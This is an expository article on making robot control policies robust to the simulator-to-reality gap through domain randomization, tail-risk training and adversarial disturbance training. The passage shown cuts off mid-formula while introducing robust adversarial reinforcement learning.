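# Adversarial environment perturbation and domain randomization for robust policies

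## Training a policy in a simulator that differs from the real system

Domain randomization and adversarial training prepare a machine-learned controller, most often a robot's, for physical conditions that its designers cannot specify exactly. Engineers train the controller in a simulation and then run it on a machine whose weight, friction or motors differ somewhat from the simulated ones. A controller fitted closely to one simulation often fails on the real machine, so both methods vary the simulated physics during training. Domain randomization varies the physics at random, while adversarial training uses an opponent that searches for the most damaging changes. The methods are easier to understand than what each one guarantees and how far the resulting robustness extends beyond the training conditions.

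### Policies, returns and dynamics

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. That rule is called the *dynamics*, or transition kernel, and is written $P$. A standard test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses a version with three motorized joints and a state of 11 numbers. The reward in such tasks typically grows with forward speed, and a fall ends the run.

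A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, either from the current state alone or from the whole history of the run. One run is an episode, and the *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in it, usually with later rewards counted at a discount:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The notation includes $P$ because the same policy earns different returns under different dynamics. Reinforcement learning searches for a high-return policy by trial and error. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy (now usually a neural network) to make actions with good consequences more likely.

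The search for a good policy takes a very large number of trials, and a half-trained policy can damage the robot or injure someone nearby. Simulation removes both obstacles. Current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

### The reality gap

A simulator's dynamics never quite match those of the real system, a mismatch roboticists call the *reality gap*. Some of it comes from parameters that are hard to measure and drift as parts wear, such as the mass of each link or the friction of a surface. The mismatch is worse for contact, because real materials deform, stick and slip, whereas fast simulators reduce contact to a few points with a simplified friction law. Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag, and a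 drop in battery voltage lowers their maximum torque. Simulated sensor noise is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas real noise varies with motion, temperature and the surface in view.

Some of these errors are wrong parameter values, and others are physical effects that the simulator leaves out. An engineer who has the wrong value for a robot's mass can try other values. But if the simulator assumes rigid bodies, no parameter setting will reproduce the bending of the robot's frame under load. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that a simulator is still an approximation even when engineers have identified its parameters very accurately.

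Reinforcement learning tends to make the gap between simulator and real system more harmful than its size suggests, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulated physics scores well in training. Even a policy that exploits no flaw can fit the training parameters too closely to work at others. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained hopper policies on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9 in the simulator's units) and tested them at other masses. The policies became unstable at masses only slightly different from their own, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. None of the three training masses gave a policy that worked across the whole range. Training on a *nominal simulator*, which sets every parameter to its single best estimate, is the same procedure with the estimated mass in place of 3, 6 or 9.

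There are two ways to measure the harm from this mismatch. Aljalbout and colleagues define a *performance gap* as the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. It is easy to compute but can make a bad policy look good, since a policy that fails equally badly in both has a gap of zero. The *transfer loss* is the best possible return on the real system minus the transferred policy's return there. It measures how much return the user loses by using the transferred policy, but the best possible return is rarely known outside mathematical proofs. Both measures matter most in *zero-shot transfer*, where the policy goes from the simulator to the real system with no further training.

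### The worst-case problem and why it is hard

One principled response is to stop pretending that the dynamics are known. The engineer writes down a set $\mathcal{P}$ of dynamics that the real system might plausibly have, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the policy whose return is highest when the least favorable member of the set turns out to be true:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

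This is the *robust MDP*, in effect a game where the agent picks a policy and an opponent, called nature, responds by choosing the dynamics from $\mathcal{P}$. If the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal{P}$, the solution is guaranteed to earn at least the computed worst-case value. If the engineer has built $\mathcal{P}$ from data, so that it contains the true dynamics only with some probability, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes this last result as an exercise.

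An ordinary MDP with finitely many states is tractable, but the robust version in general is not. Even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time as the problem grows. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. In it, an agent with no choices moves among the $n$ points of a network and earns 1 whenever it is at the starting point. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along each link so as to delay the agent from getting back to the start, under the constraint that the probabilities leading into each point add up to one, as do those leading out. The lowest value nature could ever force is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it can force that value exactly when the network contains a round trip that visits every point once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

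The constraint on incoming probabilities makes the problem hard because it ties nature's choice at one point to its choices elsewhere. Physical parameters also tie states together. For example, a floor has one friction coefficient, which applies wherever the robot steps. The problem becomes tractable if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that nature may choose the worst dynamics separately for each state, or for each state and action. But that assumption lets the floor's friction vary with the robot's state or action, which is unrealistic.

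The other obstacle is the size of the problem. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, even for a rectangular set, the standard algorithm solves a small minimization problem for every state-action pair on every pass. A grid with only ten values for each of the hopper's 11 state variables would have a hundred billion states. Neural networks avoid the grid by generalizing between states, but the algorithm still has to find the worst dynamics. For a general set, this requires a separate minimization, and *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that it is unclear how to parameterize and learn the worst kernel effectively.

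Practitioners have mostly gone around the problem, with three kinds of training:

- Domain randomization draws the simulator's parameters afresh from a chosen distribution, usually once per episode, and maximizes the average return over the draws.
- Adversarial training adds a second learner that disturbs the system, for instance by pushing on the hopper's foot, and whose reward is the negative of the agent's.
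- Action-robust training, which Chen Tessler and coauthors introduced in 2019, gives an adversary the power to alter the agent's own commands before they take effect.

### Average, worst case and tail

These methods optimize different objectives, and a small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a floor may have low, medium or high friction, and two policies earn the following returns.

| | Low friction | Medium friction | High friction | Average | Worst two of three | Worst |
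|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 66.7 | 50 | 10 |
| Policy B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The *average-case criterion*, which domain randomization uses, ranks policies by their expected return over a distribution of dynamics. If the three frictions are equally likely, A has an expected return of 66.7 and B has 60. The ranking depends on the distribution, which the engineer chose. If high friction has a probability above about 41 percent and the other two are equally likely, B ranks higher.

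Under the *worst-case criterion*, which robust MDPs use, B beats A by 60 to 10. This criterion needs only a list of what is possible, with no probabilities, but it is just as sensitive to that list. Removing high friction from the uncertainty set raises A's worst return from 10 to 90. A worst-case guarantee is therefore only as good as the judgment about what belongs in the set, and adding one far-fetched case out of caution may produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere else.

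The *tail criterion*, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the dynamics. It equals the plain average at $\epsilon=1$ and approaches the worst case as $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues applied it to simulated robots with $\epsilon=0.1$, simulating a batch of runs with random parameters and updating the policy on the worst tenth. In the friction example, A scores 50 on the worst two thirds of the cases against B's 60, and A scores higher than B only when $\epsilon$ exceeds five sixths.

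An average can hide rare failures. A policy that did very well on 99 floors and collapsed on the hundredth would still have an excellent average, and *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) cites sharp dips of this kind as the reason for preferring the tail of worst outcomes. Averages can also mislead when setting safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) warns that the average of a cost, such as the number of collisions, over randomized simulators can underestimate the cost on the real system. None of the criteria is correct in general. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, tie the choice to how critical the application is. A user who can pick the robot up and restart it has good reason to choose a policy by its average.

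### Parameters that stay fixed and disturbances that change

The friction example doesn't cover whether parameters change over time. A robot's mass is unknown but constant during an episode, while wind changes from moment to moment. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomized 95 simulator parameters of both kinds to train a robot arm to push a puck across a table. Masses and joint damping kept one value for the whole episode, while sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step.

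A policy with memory can learn an unknown feature of the environment if that feature stays fixed. Grand-Clément gives an example that can be pictured as a corridor with two doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent goes back to the corridor after each visit. The agent does not know which door is which. Without memory, its best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin each time, which gives a return of about 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. With memory, it can toss a coin once, observe the reward, and then open the good door every time, for a return of about 4.29.

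Suppose nature can swap the doors before every visit, knowing the full past but acting before the agent chooses. The policy that learned from its first visit earns 0.45, because nature can predict which door it will open next. Choosing a door by coin toss on every visit still earns 2.37, and no policy does better. If nature can swap the doors after seeing the choice, the agent earns nothing.

Fixed and changing dynamics call for different policies as well as giving different numbers. A guarantee against changing dynamics also covers fixed dynamics, which are a special case, but the reverse is not true. The stronger guarantee may require a policy that ignores useful evidence. The fixed problem is also harder to solve exactly, because the best policy may need the whole history.

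The training methods divide along this line, though not always by design. Muratore and colleagues report that drawing parameters once per episode is the most common practice and that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Part of the reason for it is practical. In a simulated stack of cubes, resizing each cube at every step would make the cubes lose contact or overlap, and restacking them would add motion with no physical cause. The matching formal model is the latent MDP, an MDP with a hidden parameter that stays fixed within an episode. Pinto and colleagues instead use an adversary that chooses a new force at every step. They argued that nobody can list every parameter that might differ, and proposed treating modelling errors as extra forces, so that unexpectedly high friction becomes a push against the direction of motion. Separate evidence is needed to show that robustness to such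 forces amounts to robustness to a friction coefficient that is wrong but constant.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence comes from proofs, simulation benchmarks, robot experiments and reports of systems in use. Only a proof can establish a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every system that meets its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tried. However, many theorems require finitely many states, or real dynamics that lie inside the set used for training, and an engineer could not check either condition for a legged robot on gravel.

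Simulation benchmarks allow clean comparisons because a researcher can change only the torso mass, for instance, and repeat the training many times. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task because results vary a good deal between runs. A single bad case can refute a claim of robustness, but good benchmark results cannot prove one, because a benchmark samples only some of the possible dynamics. Rajeswaran and colleagues, for example, used the tenth percentile of returns as a stand-in for the true worst case. The test dynamics also usually come from the same physics engine as the training dynamics, so these tests cannot reveal errors that the engine makes consistently.

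A robot experiment includes those errors automatically, but it is slow and expensive, which limits the number of trials, and it cannot be repeated exactly. Success shows that the policy tolerates one real system on the days of the test. To attribute the success to the training method, the experimenters must also test a policy trained without it on the same hardware.

Field use tests a robot over long periods in conditions that nobody selected, which experiments don't do, but it almost never includes a comparison of training methods. The general recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues is to combine a more accurate simulator with training methods that tolerate the remaining gap, then adjust the simulation after real tests and train again. When a robot built this way works in the field, we can't tell how much of its success is due to randomization or an adversary rather than the rest of the recipe.

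## Domain randomization as maximizing average return over many simulators

Domain randomization changes ordinary reinforcement learning in one place: the simulator is different in every episode. The procedure has four steps.

1. The engineer builds a simulator of the robot and its surroundings and calibrates it roughly against the real system.
2. The engineer decides which parameters should vary and gives them a probability distribution, often just a range for each one.
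3. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a value for every parameter and runs the current policy in the resulting simulator.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its return on the episodes it has collected, then goes back to step 3.

One policy trains across all the simulators, with no data from the real system. When Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push a puck, they varied the mass of each link from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default. The simulated puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg, and the real one about 0.2 kg. Training used about 100 million simulated steps, which took roughly eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

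Although the time between actions varied at every step, the average extra wait, between 1 and 8 milliseconds, stayed fixed within each episode. This practice has hardly changed since. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, still draw the parameters once per episode and hold them fixed.

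### Randomized images and randomized physics

The varying parameters can describe how the world looks or how it behaves. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which covers lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which covers masses, friction and contact forces.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to a 1997 proposal by the roboticist Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in simulation. He suggested completely randomizing every aspect of the simulator that had no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that did.

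Domain randomization with neural networks began with images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a collision-avoidance policy for a quadrotor drone in simulated hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. The policy then flew a real quadrotor using single camera images, without having trained on any real ones. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector rather than a policy. Their training images were crude renderings with random colors, checker patterns, lights and camera positions, and up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. On real photographs, the detector located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

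Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. They credit an earlier success to Rika Antonova and coauthors, who trained a robot to pivot an object in its gripper under random friction and delays. That policy had no memory, and the main change Peng and colleagues made was to add it.

Memory matters for physics because physical parameters change what the robot should do. The color of a table doesn't affect the best way to push a puck across it, so a policy can learn to ignore color at no loss. Friction affects every push, so a policy that ignores it has to compromise across different friction values. Visual and physical randomization may therefore need different schedules. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, for policies that act on camera images and written instructions, redrawing the background or camera position at every frame rather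 than once per episode improved success on real robots by roughly 3 to 8 percent. If friction were redrawn at every step, a policy with memory could no longer rely on it staying constant.

### The distribution as a prior

Let $\xi$ stand for the list of simulator parameters, $P_\xi$ for the dynamics that they produce, and $\nu$ for the distribution that the engineer chose. Domain randomization looks for the policy that maximizes

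$$J_\nu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[R(\pi,P_\xi)\right].$$

This formula averages over dynamics, whereas the robust MDP takes the minimum. Averaging requires someone to choose the probabilities. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, call $\nu$ a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing any data, and call the best policy under it the Bayes policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe their distribution as a "subjective belief" about the real system.

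The choice of prior can decide which policy wins. In the friction example, suppose high friction has probability $p$ and the other two share the rest equally. The average returns of policies A and B are then

$$J(A)=\tfrac{1-p}{2}(100+90)+10p=95-85p,\qquad J(B)=60.$$

The two policies have equal average return at $p=35/85$, or about 0.41. An engineer who gives high friction a probability of 0.40 gets policy A, and one who gives it 0.42 gets policy B. If the floor then turns out to have high friction, the first engineer's robot earns 10 and the second's earns 60. The threshold also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, and is 0.375 if it is all on medium friction and 0.44 if it is all on low.

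The prior depends on how values are sampled within a range as well as on the range itself. Peng and colleagues sampled joint damping uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.2 to 20 times the default, which puts about 35 percent of the samples below the default. Sampling uniformly on a linear scale would put only 4 percent there, so the policy would train almost entirely on joints with damping above the default.

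Training longer in simulation cannot correct a bad prior $\nu$, because the training episodes come from $\nu$ and more of them only bring the policy closer to the best one for $\nu$. Any correction has to come from the real system, either from data gathered before or between rounds of training or from what the policy observes while it runs.

### A hidden simulator and a policy with memory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models domain randomization as a latent MDP, which *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines as a set of $M$ MDPs with the same states and actions. Each episode takes place entirely in one of these MDPs, drawn at random with known probabilities, and the agent isn't told which one.

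The agent can still gather evidence. Let $b_t(m)$ be the probability, given everything observed up to step $t$, that the episode is taking place in simulator $m$. After action $a_t$ leads from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,P_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k}b_t(k)\,P_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

If the rewards also differ between simulators, each term also includes the probability of the observed reward. Suppose a robot's foot slips on 80 percent of steps on a wet floor and 20 percent of steps on a dry one, and the two floors are equally likely at first. After one slip, the probability of a wet floor is 0.8, and after two it is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. After one slip and one firm step, it is 0.5.

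The best policy chooses its action from both the current state and this belief. The belief depends on the episode's history, so the best policy generally needs memory, unlike the best policy for an ordinary MDP.

In the corridor with two doors, memory raised the return from about 2.37 to about 4.29, and the figures are the same if each door is equally likely to be the good one. Kwon and colleagues note that with $M$ simulators, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best policy with memory earns. When rewards are never negative, this is because a memoryless policy can play perfectly in whichever simulator contributes most to the average, and that simulator contributes at least $1/M$ of the total. With two doors the bound is one half, and the best memoryless policy in the corridor is close to it, earning 55 percent of the return with memory.

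A policy with memory can also benefit from acting to gather information. Suppose the robot in the friction example could take a test step, learn the friction, and then follow policy A on low and medium friction and policy B on high. If the three levels were equally likely, it would average 83.3, against 66.7 for A alone, so the test is worth taking if it reduces return by less than 16.7. The choice between A and B would no longer depend on the prior, because the robot would know the friction. A policy that can identify its simulator quickly and with little loss of return is much less sensitive to a badly chosen distribution, provided that the real dynamics resemble something in that distribution.

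Such a test can be the wrong move in every individual simulator. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo. In every training zoo the map is better, because the robot can learn to read each of those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5 percent of new maps. Training that optimizes the robot's behavior for each known zoo will never teach it to peek.

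Kwon and colleagues report that finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, even when the agent has a complete description of all the simulators. Researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any problem in NP. If the agent has to learn the simulators by trial and error, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with $M$. Learning becomes manageable when the simulators differ enough for the agent to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their proofs about transfer loss by assuming that training has already found the best policy.

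### Recurrent policies and teachers

In practice, engineers give the policy network some memory, and the network learns how to use it during training. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory with each new observation. Its inputs were the current state of the arm and puck, its own previous action, and the target position, but not mass or friction. They also tried a simpler approach, feeding the last eight states and actions to an ordinary network.

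They did give the full list of parameters to the critic, a second network that estimates how much return will follow from an action. The policy improves by following these estimates. The critic could receive the parameters because it is needed only in simulation, where they are all known. Without them, the difference between a push that fails on a sticky table and one that succeeds on a slick table would appear as noise in the critic's training data.

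The clearest evidence that such memory tracks the physics comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). In each of 10,000 simulated trials, a recurrent policy flipped the cube 50 times in a row. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the eventual average of 4 seconds. This slower start alone proves little, because the cube also began each trial in a random position. The researchers then erased the policy's memory mid-trial without changing the physics. The next flip was slower, and the following flips gradually sped up again.

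They also trained a small separate network to guess, from the memory, whether a given parameter was above or below its average. Its guesses were close to chance at the start of a trial. Later they were right more than 80 percent of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60 percent for its mass. The researchers suggest that the memory holds what the task requires, since a larger cube makes turning a face harder in a way that a heavier one does not.

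Teacher-student training has two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with the true parameters as an input. Nothing is hidden from it, so the problem is an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve. Then a student policy learns to copy the teacher's actions in the same randomized simulators, using only what the real robot's sensors could supply and a history of recent observations and actions. Only the student runs on the robot. The teacher need not be a neural network. Yonezawa and colleagues mention work by Yan and coauthors on a two-legged robot, in which a model-based calculation with access to the true dynamics provided the supervision.

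Copying the teacher has drawbacks because the student faces a latent MDP. A teacher that receives the friction coefficient gains nothing from taking a step to test the friction, so the student has no such steps to copy. And when the history does not yet reveal the simulator, a student that minimizes its squared error learns the average of what the teacher would do in each possible simulator. If the teacher would steer left in one simulator and right in another, the student goes straight ahead. Training the student further with reinforcement learning can fix this, but it makes the method less simple.

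### Setting the distribution by hand or by success

Most engineers begin by choosing the randomization ranges themselves, and a range that is too wide can be as bad as one that is too narrow. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) randomized a task in which a robot swings a peg on a rope into a hole. The task was impossible in many of the simulators, because the peg was larger than the hole or the rope was too short. Even when the task is solvable in every simulator, wide ranges can make training unstable and the policy overcautious. Yonezawa and colleagues address this by adding the learned action to a conventional controller's output, so the policy only has to learn a correction.

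*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves. Training starts with a single simulator at the calibrated values, so each range has zero width. From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, samples the others from their ranges, and records how many flips and turns the policy completes. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them and moves the end outward by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, or back in if the average is below a low one.

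By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, far beyond any real uncertainty about gravity in OpenAI's laboratory. The range shows how much variation the policy can handle and no longer represents a belief about the real robot. The reasoning was that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulator, so with enough variety it has to learn to adapt, and even implausible simulators are useful practice. But the method tests one parameter's extreme at a time, so good results at each end of each range do not establish that the policy copes when several parameters are extreme together.

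Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, object to a different feature. The original implementation spent half of its training time at the boundaries, which biases the policy toward extreme cases, and it works only with uniform ranges. Their alternative, DORAEMON, states the goal directly. It makes the distribution as spread out as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough:

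$$\max_{\nu,\,\pi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi,\nu)\ge\alpha.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of spread that, on a bounded range, is largest for the uniform distribution. The engineer has to define success, such as a box ending within some distance of its target, and choose the success rate $\alpha$.

The algorithm alternates between training the policy and moving the distribution a limited distance. It estimates the success rate under a proposed distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run, so an episode whose parameters would be twice as likely under the proposal counts double. These estimates can be too optimistic, so the success rate sometimes falls below $\alpha$ after a move. When this happens, the algorithm looks for the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate and continues from there. Tiboni and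 colleagues found this step crucial for recovering the policy's performance.

They illustrate the idea with a motorized cart that must hold its place on a frictionless slope of unknown angle. If the cart's strongest push is weaker than its weight, no policy can hold it on the steepest slopes. The constraint limits how much probability those slopes can receive but does not exclude them. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, up to half of the training episodes could fail. A lower $\alpha$ is not necessarily worse, because the policy then trains on a wider distribution and may succeed in more of the possible simulators.

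### Looking for informative simulators

Training in some simulators improves a policy more than training in others. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, show this with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varies between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than agents trained uniformly on all of it.

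An engineer rarely knows in advance which settings are hard, so the method learns to find them. A group of samplers proposes parameter values, and the update rule pushes the samplers apart so that they do not all propose the same ones. The current policy runs in each proposed simulator and in a reference simulator with default values, and a classifier network learns to tell the two kinds of run apart. A sampler earns a higher reward when the classifier assigns a higher probability that its run came from a randomized simulator. As the policy improves on those settings, its behavior there becomes harder to distinguish from its behavior in the reference simulator, and the samplers shift to other settings.

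In the lunar lander, the samplers spread their proposals almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps. They then concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000 steps, and afterwards turned to weak ones. The reward measures unusual behavior, which is only a stand-in for difficulty, since a policy can behave differently in a simulator and still do well there. The engineer also has to fix the outer ranges beforehand. (Mehta and colleagues abbreviate their method to ADR, and so does OpenAI for automatic domain randomization. The two methods are unrelated.)

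### Fitting the distribution to real data

The methods above use only simulation. A second group uses measurements from the real system, and for these the distribution becomes a belief again.

SimOpt, a procedure by Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between simulation and reality. They train a policy on the current distribution, then run it a few times on the real robot and in simulators with many different parameter values. They shift the distribution toward the values whose simulated motion best matches the real motion, and train again. Each shift is small, because the policy that produced the data was trained on the old distribution and may behave erratically far from it. The method needs only part of the real robot's state and no real-world reward. In the peg task, nobody had to measure how stretchy the rope was.

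Rajeswaran and colleagues had earlier proposed a Bayesian version of the same loop, in which each trial on the target system raises the probability of parameter values that make the observed motion likely. They tested it only with a second simulator standing in for the real system.

*DROPO* (2022) avoids running a policy that is only partly suited to the robot on hardware, which can be dangerous. The engineer records a set of movements on the real robot only once, by any safe means. The method replays the recorded actions in simulators drawn from a candidate distribution, computes how probable the recorded next states are, and adjusts the distribution to maximize that probability. Policy training starts only after that. The engineer can compare states after several actions instead of one.

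Suppose that the real system is one of the simulators in the family, and that no other mixture of simulators would produce the same transitions. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, under some further regularity conditions, a distribution fitted this way shrinks to a single point at the true parameters as the data grow. With unlimited data, the method becomes plain system identification, with no randomization. The spread of the fitted distribution reflects a shortage of data and does not account for effects that the simulator omits, such as a bending frame or a worn gear. An engineer who worries about such effects has a reason to keep some extra randomization even after a good fit.

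### Training on the worst simulators

All the methods so far maximize an average, whatever distribution they use. EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al.) keeps the prior but optimizes the tail criterion instead. In each round it draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy only on the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns.

Training on only the worst episodes from the beginning was unstable when $\epsilon$ was small. The underlying algorithm learns by making successful behavior more likely, and an untrained policy has little success in its worst tenth of episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst ones for the next 100. The table gives the returns of their simulated hopper over a grid of parameter values.

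| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator at average values | 1710 | 1140 | 414 |
| All episodes ($\epsilon=1$) | 3224 | 1060 | 1354 |
| Worst half | 3122 | 1009 | 1196 |
| Worst tenth | 3063 | 579 | 2848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2889 | 502 | 2633 |

Compared with training on all episodes, training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half slightly lowered both measures. Going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth lowered the 10th percentile. At a twentieth, each update uses only 12 episodes.

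The algorithm also differs slightly from the stated objective. The objective concerns the simulators in which the policy's average return is lowest, but the algorithm runs one episode per simulator and keeps the episodes with the lowest returns. Some of these come from easy simulators with unlucky starts, so part of the training is spent on episodes that went badly by chance.

EPOpt still depends on the prior. In the friction example with $\epsilon=0.1$, policy A's score is its average return over the worst tenth of cases. For $p$ below 0.1, that tenth consists of all the high-friction cases and enough medium-friction ones to fill it, so A's score is $90-800p$. Policy B overtakes A at $p=0.0375$, compared with 0.41 under the plain average, so the engineer now has to judge whether high friction has a probability above about 4 percent.

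The tail criterion can also be read as a game in which an opponent reweights the engineer's distribution over simulators to lower the policy's average return, but may not multiply any simulator's probability by more than $1/\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=1$ the opponent can change nothing, so the criterion is the plain average. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the opponent can put more weight on the simulators where the policy does worst, so the criterion moves toward the worst case.

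## Adversarial training as a game against a disturbance

The implicit opponent in EPOpt can make some simulators in the engineer's distribution more likely, but it cannot add one that the distribution leaves out. Adversarial training uses an actual opponent, a second learner that disturbs the simulated system while the agent trains. The engineer no longer needs a distribution over simulators but must decide where the opponent can act and how strongly.

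### The opponent in control theory

The idea of treating a disturbance as an opponent is older than deep reinforcement learning. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe designing a controller that works acceptably for a whole family of systems and disturbances as a central problem of control theory. The two dominant approaches in the 1960s and early 1970s either allowed small perturbations around a nominal model or treated disturbances as Gaussian noise. Some researchers already wanted to design for the worst disturbance, as in a game, but the theory of games that unfold over time was not yet developed enough to give them general methods.

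H-infinity control turned the game into a design method. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $z$ the error that the controller should keep small, such as a pendulum's distance from upright. The controller has to limit how much any disturbance can be amplified:

$$\int_0^\infty z^\top z\,dt\ \le\ \kappa^2\int_0^\infty w^\top w\,dt\qquad\text{for every } w,$$

starting from rest. The number $\kappa$ caps the ratio of total error to total disturbance. Finding such a controller amounts to a game in which the controller picks its input $u$ and an opponent picks $w$:

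$$V^*=\min_u\max_w\int_0^\infty\left(z^\top z-\kappa^2 w^\top w\right)dt.$$

The second term charges the opponent for the force it uses, so it gains only from disturbances that do more damage than they cost.

This game also covers errors in the model. Suppose that a robot's torso carries an extra half kilogram at its center that the simulator omits. By Newton's laws, the real robot moves exactly as the simulated one would if an extra force acted on its torso, equal to 4.9 newtons downward plus 0.5 newtons opposing the acceleration for each meter per second squared. The modelling error therefore acts as a disturbance that depends on the robot's own motion. This disturbance causes errors in the motion, which change the disturbance, and the loop can become unstable. By the small gain theorem, this cannot happen when the amplification around the loop is less than one. If the controller caps the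 amplification from disturbance to motion error at $\kappa$, the system stays stable under any stable modelling error whose own amplification is below $1/\kappa$, and the designer does not have to list those errors in advance.

The theory gives exact solutions for linear systems, but nonlinear ones are much harder. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, journal version 2005) proposed learning the solution instead. It adds $\kappa^2w^\top w$ to the agent's reward, as a bonus for withstanding the disturbance $w$, and trains three components together: a critic that estimates future reward, an actor that chooses the control input, and a disturber that chooses $w$. The actor and the disturber add random noise to their outputs. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts toward the noise it just tried and the disturber shifts away from it.

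On a pendulum with linearized dynamics, the learned actor and disturber came close to the exact H-infinity solution. Morimoto and Doya then trained a controller to swing up a nonlinear pendulum weighing 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The controller still succeeded when the weight was raised to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, where a standard reinforcement learning controller failed, although the standard controller needed fewer swings under the training conditions. The test covers only one altered pendulum, with two state variables. The engineer also has to set $\kappa$, and if it is too small, the penalty on disturbance is too weak for the game to have a solution.

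### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues brought this approach to neural networks and larger simulated robots under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). At each step, the agent and the adversary both observe the state $s_t$. The agent chooses its motor commands $a_t$, the adversary chooses forces $d_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from all three. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\sigma$ the adversary's, the value of the game is

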